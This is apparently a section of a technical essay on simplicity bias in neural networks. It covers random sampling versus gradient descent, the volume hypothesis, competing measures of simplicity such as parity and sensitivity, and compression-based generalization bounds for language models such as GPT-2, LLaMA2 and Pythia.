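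Muon, a newer optimizer that has spread quickly because it trains faster, equalizes the strength of the directions in each update to a layer's weights, so strong patterns lose much of their head start over weak ones. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version and found that it trains faster because it skips the step-by-step growth in complexity seen with gradient descent. In their experiments, networks trained with Muon had trouble finding structure that several tasks shared. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) replies that the noise from small batches restores the step-by-step growth. Any simplicity bias that comes from the optimizer can therefore change when engineers switch to a faster method or a different batch size.

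### Training as random sampling

If random parameters already favour simple functions, the optimizer may not need a simplicity bias of its own. To test this, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) estimated two probabilities for each function that fits a training set. The first is the probability that SGD ends at that function, and the second is the probability of getting it by drawing random parameters and keeping only networks that fit. The second depends only on the prior over functions.

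For the first, they trained each network from between 10,000 and a million random starts and stopped each run once it classified every training example correctly. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. For the second, they used the Gaussian process approximation for infinitely wide networks. The data included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, always with two classes.

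Under random sampling, the probabilities of the functions that fit the training data differed by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found the few most probable functions, which had low complexity and made few errors, and it found each of them about as often as random sampling would. Adam and three other optimizers gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of the bias, and that the optimizer and its settings make smaller differences.

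Their approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the agreement may not hold for narrower ones. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real training probably doesn't sample exactly this way. They note that gradient descent shrinks errors exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, as in the calculation above, so it doesn't sample settings evenly within a region of good solutions. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending up in a particular region is proportional to that region's size.

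### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method called guess and check. They drew random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly, then tested it on new examples. With small training sets, these networks did about as well as networks trained with SGD.

They explained this with the volume hypothesis, which is that networks that generalize well fill much more of the parameter space than other networks that fit the training data. An optimizer would then find them simply because there are so many. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that the hypothesis can hold even if each region of good solutions is small, as long as there are enough regions.

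Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of initial weights. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 small convolutional networks fitted to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 training images. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

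Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network, so its outputs are large too. As soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, the loss and its gradients are close to zero. Training then stops with some images still close to the boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because it doesn't change a ReLU network's answers.

Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. SGD improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the training data. Increasing the width of the networks helped SGD but did little for guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein concluded that SGD has a useful bias of its own.

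These experiments had at most 32 training images, because guess and check quickly becomes impractical with more images. Random guessing matches 32 two-class labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries. SGD's advantage with so few images might not hold for larger training sets.

### From 30 to 600 training images

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found the opposite with larger training sets. They used a technique from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their tasks, typical networks with low training loss did at least as well on test data as those trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

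Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement and tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite. The base network had 75,958 parameters, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. Each learned to sort images into ten classes from 30, 300 or 600 examples of either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing.

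Guess and check would never finish on these tasks, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many settings give each pair of training and test accuracies. It starts with the same estimate for every pair and takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time. After each step, it raises the estimate for its current pair. It always accepts a move to a pair with a lower estimate but often rejects a move to one with a higher estimate, which drives it towards rare pairs. Once it has visited all pairs about equally often, it repeats the walk with smaller increases. When the increases are tiny, the estimates show how common the pairs are relative to one another. Several walks ran in parallel over different ranges of accuracy, and the longest runs took almost four weeks.

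Randomly sampling from the settings that classify every training image correctly would most likely give the test accuracy that the most settings share. The table compares this accuracy with that of the same networks trained with Adam, using either all the images at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). It lists the test accuracies in percent, in the order random / GD / SGD.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
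|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
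| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient descent outperformed random sampling by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images, 8 to 17 with 300, and 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and his co-authors conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the amount of data grows.

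The trend is clear from 30 to 300 images but less clear from 300 to 600. For the deeper network on MNIST, GD's lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points. SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases, but by less than the variation between its runs.

A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods improve, so it helps to compare errors. On MNIST, the base network found by random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained with GD with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the base network fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment therefore only partly reconciles the earlier results. Random sampling still did worse than GD in every case at 600 images, and networks with binary weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

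Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied ReLU networks chosen uniformly at random from all those of width *W* and depth *D* that fit *n* training examples. They proved that if a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* can explain the data, the error on new examples is very likely to be at most *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the smaller network fits inside the larger one in so many ways that parameter settings that copy its behaviour greatly outnumber those that fit the examples by accident.

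This bound gets worse as the network gets wider, but that alone doesn't show that the error grows. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. It proves that, in this setting, guess and check gets worse with width and gradient descent can beat it. It also proves that guess and check gets better with depth, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein observed. In Pakman's experiments, wider networks usually did better even under random sampling. Nobody can yet extrapolate confidently from these cases to networks that are both very wide and very deep.

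### What this leaves of premise 2

Premise 2 holds up fairly well for small networks. Training preserves the preference for simple functions, and ordinary gradient descent often seems to strengthen it. But apart from those by Mingard and colleagues, the experiments that compare random sampling with gradient descent mostly measured accuracy on new examples, which is only indirect evidence of simplicity. Gradient descent also favours small norms, smooth patterns and functions it can learn one input at a time, and none of these properties is the same as having a short description.

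The source of the bias matters for compressibility because a function that random parameters often produce has a short description, whichever optimizer found it. If random parameters produce a function with probability *p*, the code behind the bound for ordinary maps needs only about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits to describe it, given the architecture.

If gradient descent instead tends to find rare solutions, this code becomes less useful. Specifying a solution in a region that makes up a thousandth of the settings that fit the data takes about ten more bits than specifying a typical one. The rare solutions could still have short descriptions in another code, but showing this would require a separate argument about which solutions gradient descent tends to find. One can always describe a trained network as the output of its training program, but that description has to include the training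 data.

Scherlis and Belrose tried to measure *p* for trained networks by estimating the probability that random parameters land near a network's own and behave almost identically. As expected, this probability fell as a language model trained and took in more information. It was also lower for an image network deliberately trained to do badly on new images than for one trained normally.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the trained function is 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the parameters at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion, so the estimate shows no compression. The true description could be much shorter, because the method usually underestimates the probability and counts only settings near the trained one, not distant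 settings that compute the same function.

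## Simple by which measure

Premise 3 is that the learned function has a short description. Much of the evidence so far concerns other measures of simplicity, such as how smooth the function is or how large the weights are. That evidence supports the premise only if functions that are simple by those measures usually have short descriptions too.

### What each measure counts

Lempel–Ziv complexity, the pattern count used in most of the experiments on seven-bit functions, depends on the order in which a function's table lists the inputs. In counting order, the function that returns its first bit has a table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Shuffling the inputs would make the same function's table look random.

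For functions of continuous inputs, researchers often measure simplicity by frequency. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) evaluates networks with two inputs on a 64-by-64 grid to get a greyscale picture of each function, then breaks the picture down into waves. Broad gradients have low frequencies and fine ripples have high ones. The measure is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by their strength.

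Sensitivity plays a similar role for functions of bits. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For example, the majority function on three bits has eight possible inputs. At the two where all the bits agree, no single flip changes the output. At each of the other six, flipping either of the two bits in the majority changes it. The average sensitivity is therefore 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5.

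Polynomial degree leads to the same number. If inputs and outputs are −1 or +1, every function of bits is a unique sum of products of its inputs. The majority of three bits is

½*x*<sub>1</sub> + ½*x*<sub>2</sub> + ½*x*<sub>3</sub> − ½*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>

which has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the fact that average sensitivity equals the sum of the degrees, each multiplied by its squared coefficient. Here that is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5.

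The norm of the weights is a property of the parameters, so networks that compute the same function can have different norms. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the norm but not the function.

### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity avoids some of this arbitrariness, because its values in two general-purpose languages A and B differ by at most a constant *c*. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s:

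|*K*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*

This is because the shortest program for *x* in B becomes a program for *x* in A if we put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. This adds only the length of the interpreter, whatever *x* is. The same works in the other direction, so *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

This constant can easily exceed the 128 bits in the table of a seven-bit function, so two languages can rank these functions in completely different orders. For example, a language can make one particular table filled in by coin flips the simplest object by reserving the one-bit program 0 for it and putting a 1 in front of every other program. Calling one seven-bit function simpler than another therefore always depends on a choice of code, and some philosophers object that this choice contains a hidden assumption about the world.

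### Parity

The table below compares six functions of *n* bits, for large *n*. A weighted majority gives each bit its own weight in the vote. The last column is about ordinary networks with standard initial weights, trained on far fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> examples.

| Function | Description | Average sensitivity | Does gradient descent learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | short | 1 | yes |
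| Majority | short | about 0.8√*n* | yes |
| Weighted majority, arbitrary weights | usually *n*²/2 bits or more | at most about 0.8√*n* | yes |
| Parity | short | *n* | usually not |
| Pseudorandom function | short | about *n*/2 | no |
| Random table | about 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits | about *n*/2 | no |

In these examples, gradient descent learns the functions with low sensitivity, whether or not they have short descriptions.

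Parity is whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. A program of fixed size can compute it for inputs of any length by going through the bits and switching its answer at every 1. But flipping any bit changes the answer, so no function has a higher sensitivity, as *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) points out.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) describe a small network that computes parity, with a single hidden layer of *n* + 1 ReLUs and a norm of at most 6*n*<sup>1.5</sup>. It adds up the inputs and applies a zigzag function that alternates between the two parity values across the *n* + 1 possible totals. But they proved that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than guessing, at least with Gaussian initial weights and a little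 random noise in each step.

The gradient for a hidden neuron depends on how strongly parity correlates with whether the neuron is active. For random weights and *n* input bits, the average square of this correlation is below 6*e*<sup>−*n*/4</sup>, which is less than one in ten billion for 100 bits. The noise is much larger than this signal, so the weights change at random.

Different initial weights can remove the difficulty. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network soon learns the parity of all its inputs perfectly if its first-layer weights start as random choices of +1 or −1. Each neuron's weighted sum then gives the number of inputs that have the same sign as their weights, which determines the parity up to a fixed sign. Adding Gaussian noise of order 1/*n* to these weights does no harm, but large enough noise prevents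 learning.

Transformers also struggle with parity. Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes parity on long inputs, even tiny random changes to its parameters alter many of its answers. The parameter settings that compute parity on long inputs therefore fill very little of the parameter space. The problem disappears if the transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, since each step then depends on only two bits. Recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time, learn parity easily.

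Low average sensitivity isn't always enough either. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that for long enough inputs, almost every random transformer has some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. The function that returns the first bit has no such inputs, so almost no random transformer computes it correctly at every length. Trained transformers still learned it at moderate lengths but failed on parity.

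Parity is only weak evidence against premise 3. The premise can hold even if networks fail to learn many functions with short descriptions, as long as the functions they do learn have short descriptions. Networks learning smooth functions with long descriptions would be stronger evidence against it.

### Smooth functions with long descriptions

A quadratic function of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million coefficients, one for each number, each square and each product of two different numbers. Its degree is only 2, and if the coefficients are small, it can vary gently from one image to the next. But if they are also arbitrary, specifying the function at 8 bits per coefficient takes about 38 million bits.

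Most weighted majorities of bits are also simple by one measure and complex by another. With 1,000 input bits, their average sensitivity is at most about 25, but most take roughly half a million bits or more to describe. This follows from the same counting argument as for coin flips, because there are so many weighted majorities.

Very low sensitivity does limit how many input bits matter. Friedgut proved that a function with average sensitivity *I* agrees on all but a share ε of inputs with a function that depends on at most 2<sup>*O*(*I*/ε)</sup> of the bits. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, found that a few tokens, which are words or pieces of words, also dominate in the language models GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. They gave each model 256 tokens. Five to ten of these each had at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, though every token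 had some.

A function can depend mainly on a few tokens and still have no short description. With a vocabulary of 50,000, five tokens can form about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations, and the correct outputs for them may or may not follow a short rule.

### Functions that only look random

A cipher with a 256-bit key defines a function that a short, fast program can compute. If the cipher is secure, no feasible test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips without the key. Lempel–Ziv compression therefore finds no patterns in the table of its outputs, and the average sensitivity is about *n*/2, as for a random table. Networks cannot learn such a function from examples, because good predictions would distinguish it from a random function. For the same reason, no feasible method can recover the program from the outputs.

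Here the upper limit that compression software gives on a function's description length is far too high. When the limit is low, however, it proves that the function has a short description, which neither low frequency nor low sensitivity can prove.

The best support for premise 3 therefore comes from the seven-bit experiments, which estimated how far whole tables could be compressed, and from the argument that probable functions have short codes. The constant in the invariance theorem still weakens the evidence from the seven-bit functions. Evidence that networks learn smooth patterns first, or react little to changes in single inputs, supports the premise only if something also makes the coefficients follow a pattern.

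### How activation functions change the bias

Some networks have no preference for smooth functions. Teney and colleagues drew random parameters for many network designs. As in the seven-bit experiments, larger weights made the functions of tanh networks more complex but not those of ReLU networks. Adding layers had the same effect. Networks with sine or Gaussian activation functions behaved like tanh networks. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, while multiplying internal values by one another raised it.

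Transformers contain both of these components. An untrained GPT-2 generated fairly compressible sequences, and switching its activation function to tanh or sine made them less compressible. A network built to give every frequency equal weight produced random functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was useless in practice.

In the later *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each task. They trained networks with a fixed activation function, adjusted its shape to improve results on held-out data, and repeated the process. For image classification, the search produced a function close to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and accuracy barely improved.

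More irregular activation functions did better at predicting numerical values and on many tabular datasets. Networks trained with them also had higher total variation, which is the total size of the rises and falls in the output along a straight line between two examples. ReLU's bias therefore suits image classification, the task on which researchers refined many of these designs, better than it suits some other tasks.

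Modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27, is easy to describe. But its output repeatedly jumps from 26 back to 0, so the function has high frequencies. For such tasks, the search found activation functions that resembled sine waves, and networks that used them learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks. Here a weaker bias towards smooth functions made it easier to find a function with a short description.

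### Measuring simplicity in larger models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested a version of total variation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. They smoothed one model's activation functions in steps, which should strengthen simplicity bias, and trained it further each time. The total variation score stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, but the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image features to its sensitivity to fine detail rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

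They argue that total variation does not distinguish complex functions from simple ones with large outputs. Multiplying a function by ten, for instance, multiplies its total variation by ten but makes it no harder to describe. Their own ratio has a different problem, because it concerns frequencies within the image, such as those of sharp edges. Teney and colleagues warn against confusing these with the function's frequencies, which reflect how often similar images get different labels.

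The best strength of the bias also varied by task. The best activation functions for CIFAR-10 were smoother than those for a collection of wildlife photographs, and models with a weaker bias were mostly more robust to deliberate attacks.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted polynomials to a network's output along lines between examples in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. Their measure, the effective degree, adds up the degrees of the terms, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 in 27 ways. The gap between training and test accuracy tended to be larger in versions with a higher effective degree, but smaller in versions with a larger weight norm.

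They also followed a network that was learning division modulo 97 and memorised its training examples long before it could solve new ones. The effective degree rose while the network memorised and fell once it began to generalise, but the norm rose throughout. The final network was therefore simpler than the memorising one by effective degree and more complex by norm.

### Do the measures agree in practice?

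One defence is that parity and ciphers are contrived, and the measures agree on the functions networks usually compute. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and Lempel–Ziv complexity correlated closely across their random networks, and Mingard and colleagues found that several measures agreed on seven-bit functions.

That is good evidence for small networks, but the networks in the first of these comparisons had only two inputs. A quadratic function of two inputs has six coefficients, so a smooth function of two inputs almost inevitably has a short description. A quadratic function of 3,072 inputs has 4.7 million coefficients, so smoothness no longer implies a short description. The studies of larger image models found that some measures of simplicity diverged, and they did not compare any of them with description length.

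The defence could still hold for large networks if training on photographs and text leads them to learn smooth functions whose coefficients follow a pattern. To settle this, researchers would have to find the pattern, or at least show that they can store the trained network in far fewer bits, rather than just measure smoothness more carefully.

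## What Occam bounds prove about trained networks

If a trained network fits in a small enough file, it is very unlikely to do much worse on new data than on its training data. Researchers call this theorem an Occam bound. To compute one, they have to produce a short description of the network, so these bounds are directly relevant to premise 3. Some researchers also think the bounds explain why networks generalize, but some philosophers disagree.

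### Deriving the bound

Suppose someone picks a model before seeing any data. Its training error is then like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. With many examples it will probably be close to the true error, which is the average error on new examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. If the *m* examples are independent and the loss on each lies in a range of width Δ, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by *t* or more is at most

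exp(−2*mt*<sup>2</sup>/Δ<sup>2</sup>)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, Δ is 1. With 60,000 examples, the chance of a gap of half a percentage point or more is then at most 5%.

This doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training picks a model for its low error on these examples. With enough models to pick from, some will fit the examples by luck. So a guarantee for the trained network has to cover every model that training could have picked.

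The union bound makes this possible. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. We can therefore choose a total risk δ, such as 5%, and divide it among the models, giving model *h* the share δ*P*(*h*). We have to fix the weights *P*(*h*) before seeing the data, and they must add up to at most 1. Setting Hoeffding's limit equal to each model's share and solving for *t* gives

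gap ≤ Δ√((log 1/*P*(*h*) + log 1/δ) / (2*m*))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks.

The weights can come from a code. If no codeword is the beginning of another, we can give a model with a codeword of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and the weights will add up to at most 1. Then log 1/*P*(*h*) is the length of the codeword in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. Writing this length as *L*(*h*) gives the Occam bound:

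gap ≤ Δ√((*L*(*h*) + log 1/δ) / (2*m*))

A model compressed to 8,000 bits has an *L*(*h*) of about 5,545 nats. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05 again, log 1/δ is about 3 and the gap is at most √(5,548/120,000), or about 0.215, so a model with no training errors gets at least 78% of new examples right. A network with 100,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits, and the formula then limits the gap to 4.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

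The bound is also consistent with the random-label experiments. A network that reproduces random labels for 60,000 examples in ten classes almost certainly needs a codeword of about 199,000 bits or more. The formula then gives a bound of at least 1.07, which does not rule out complete failure on new data.

The derivation doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the training method. In Wilson's procedure, one trains a network with any optimizer, measures its training error and the size of the stored file, and puts both into the formula. Held-out examples can give a much tighter limit on the error, because training did not use them to pick the network. The Occam bound is interesting because it can help explain why the error is low.

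Researchers must choose the code before they see the data. Otherwise, someone could train a network on random labels and then invent a code that gives this network a one-bit codeword, and the formula would wrongly limit the gap to about 0.6 percentage points. The codeword doesn't need to specify anything fixed in advance, such as the architecture or the random starting weights. It does need to specify choices made after seeing the data, so researchers who try eight settings and keep the best must add three bits.

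The prior over functions can also serve as the weights in an Occam bound, because it depends only on the architecture and on how the parameters are drawn. A network's simplicity bias therefore gives a good bound whenever random parameters often produce a particular function that fits the data.

### Bounds for language models

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the use of compressed networks in such bounds to 2019 work by Zhou and colleagues on image networks. Language models are harder because Hoeffding's inequality needs a finite Δ, and their loss has no upper limit. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

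In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) limited the loss by mixing random guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a 10% share of guessing, no token gets a probability below about 1 in 500,000, so the loss never exceeds about 19 bits. Tokens in a text also depend on one another, so the researchers counted each document as one independent example. That left far fewer examples than parameters, so they needed extreme compression.

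The researchers therefore trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in a way that made it compressible from the start. The weights began at random values that a short seed can reproduce. Training adjusted only a list of numbers, which a fixed random rule turned into changes to the weights. The file had to contain little more than this list, which the researchers varied in length from 5,000 to 200,000 numbers.

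The best bound, for a compressed model, was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The same model trained normally had a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits. However, its loss on held-out text was only 4.35 bits, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. The compressed model's loss was 10.53 bits, or about 1 in 1,500, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The guarantee therefore covers only a model that is too poor for practical use.

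The bounds depended on structure in the text. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence during training made the bounds worse, and the one on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as an example instead. This raised *m* to 9 billion for one dataset and 1.2 trillion for another. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which doesn't require independent examples. Azuma's inequality compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the text before it.

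The resulting guarantee is narrower. If the training text contains "She opened the door and saw a", the guarantee covers the other words that could have come next, but not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a model still has to generalize to get a good bound, because many words could follow most passages. They also estimated the quantity that the bound limits for GPT-2 models, and it correlated very strongly with performance on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because they compared only four sizes of GPT-2 and almost any measure of quality improves with size.

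With so many more examples, they could use ordinary pretrained models and round the weights to a few bits each. The table shows their bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models in bits per token. Random guessing gives 14.97.

| Model | 2 bits per parameter | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| 13 billion parameters | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

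All these bounds are much better than guessing, and they apply to models that write good text. They get worse as the models get larger because the file grows while the number of examples stays at 1.2 trillion.

The same study compared GPT-2 with tables that record how often each token follows the previous ones. A table that used one previous token had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table had so many entries that the bound rose to 22.4 bits, worse than guessing. A compressed GPT-2 limited to the same four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits. Language models evidently store the statistics of short sequences in much less space than these tables do, though a more compact encoding of the table would narrow the difference.

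### A bound for compute-optimal models

In practice, developers usually train larger models on more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied compute-optimal training, which splits a compute budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss. This takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Their main theorem limits the loss *R*<sub>sq</sub> of a model after rounding its parameters and mixing in some random guessing:

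*R*<sub>sq</sub> ≤ *R̂*<sub>h</sub> + *C* log *V* + Σ√*C* + √(2*C*) + (*R̂*<sub>q</sub> − *R̂*<sub>h</sub>)

Here *R̂*<sub>h</sub> is the original model's training loss, *R̂*<sub>q</sub> is its training loss after rounding, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. *C* is the length of the model's description per training token. It equals (*N*/*D*) × *b* log 2 for *N* parameters of *b* bits each and *D* training tokens, plus a negligible amount for the failure probability δ and for tuning the bound. All losses are in nats.

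Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, in which *C* is about 1/9.

| Term | What it measures | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| *C* log *V* | description length per token, multiplied by the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√*C* | how far the loss on each token strays from what the model itself would expect | 0.03 |
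| √(2*C*) | the cost of mixing in random guesses | 0.47 |
| *R̂*<sub>q</sub> − *R̂*<sub>h</sub> | the rise in training loss from rounding | 0.10 |

These terms add up to a gap of about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the model's loss is at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 45.

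In the earlier token-level bound, the main term was proportional to √*C*, which is 1/3 when *C* is 1/9. Here the main term is proportional to *C*. The improvement comes from a new inequality that accounts for how much the losses vary, whereas Azuma's uses only the range they could cover.

The researchers tested the theorem on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training data and intermediate snapshots are public. They used snapshots taken after about 20 training tokens per parameter, interpolating for the two smallest models, and rounded the parameters to 4 bits.

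The bounds improved with model size because larger models had lower training loss, less variation in the loss and less damage from rounding. The descriptions did not become shorter relative to the data. With 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, *C* is the same for every model, and the terms *C* log *V* and √(2*C*) add about 2 nats at every size.

They excluded the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding method failed on it. They suggest it failed because the model's snapshot came from the end of training, after the learning rate had dropped. The other bounds remain valid, but the trend doesn't include the largest model. The failure shows that a bound depends on the compression method as well as the network. As with the other token-level bounds, the guarantee covers only passages from the training data.

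The same figures limit how much a model can have memorised. With 4 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the file holds 0.2 bits per training token. Encoding the text with the trained model still takes about 2.9 bits per token, so the file can hold only a small part of that information.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the information it takes in during training instead of by its parameters. For compute-optimal language models, this description takes about 1 bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even if we assume that rounding doesn't make the model worse. In the formula above, going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce the two largest terms from about 2 nats to 0.6.

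### The objection from model classes

In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of the class of models a learner can choose from. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), the theory favors a simpler class because it has better guarantees, though what we already know about the problem limits how simple the class should be. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, without acknowledging the change. They know of no theorem that links a single model's simplicity to generalization in a comparable way. In their view, calling a small norm or a short program "simple" makes an assumption about the data look like an established principle.

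They point out that a simple class can consist entirely of complex models. Suppose someone chooses the outputs of 1,000 functions by coin flips and lists the functions before seeing any data. Each function has a long description, but a learner limited to this list has little chance of fitting 60,000 examples by luck, and the gap between training and test error is at most about 0.9 percentage points. By contrast, the curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number, α, yet they can produce every possible labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points.

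The Occam bound is sensible in both cases. Identifying one of the 1,000 functions takes about 10 bits, so each has a short codeword in a code based on the list, and the bound is again about 0.9 points. Matching arbitrary labels usually requires specifying α with about as many bits as there are labels, so its codeword is long.

The first case also supports part of the objection, because it shows that the bound doesn't favour functions people would call simple. The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives the shortest codewords to tables of coin flips.

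Sterkenburg and colleagues accept in a footnote that compression bounds apply to individual models, but they reply that a tight bound depends on an assumption about the data.

This is a good reply to the claim that networks generalize because they prefer short descriptions. It is weaker against a bound for a network that someone has already compressed, since the file size is then a measurement. If a network with few training errors fits in 8,000 bits, the guarantee requires only that the examples are independent and that the code was chosen before seeing them. We need an assumption about the data to explain why training found such a network, or to expect it to find one on other data. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that classical theory leaves a similar question open, because it doesn't explain why a small class contains a model that fits.

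Their claim is therefore too strong if simplicity means a short codeword in a code fixed beforehand. It is more convincing if simplicity means small norms or smoothness, which do not by themselves provide a short codeword. Bounds based on weight norms exist, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that these work by defining a class of models and are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

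### Unreadable files and incompressible networks

A compressed file can guarantee low error and still be unreadable. In the compressed GPT-2 with the document-level bound, a random rule spreads the effect of each stored number over many weights, so there is no reason to expect any single number to mean something by itself. At 2 bits per parameter, LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 billion bits, which is short enough for the bound but far too long for anyone to read.

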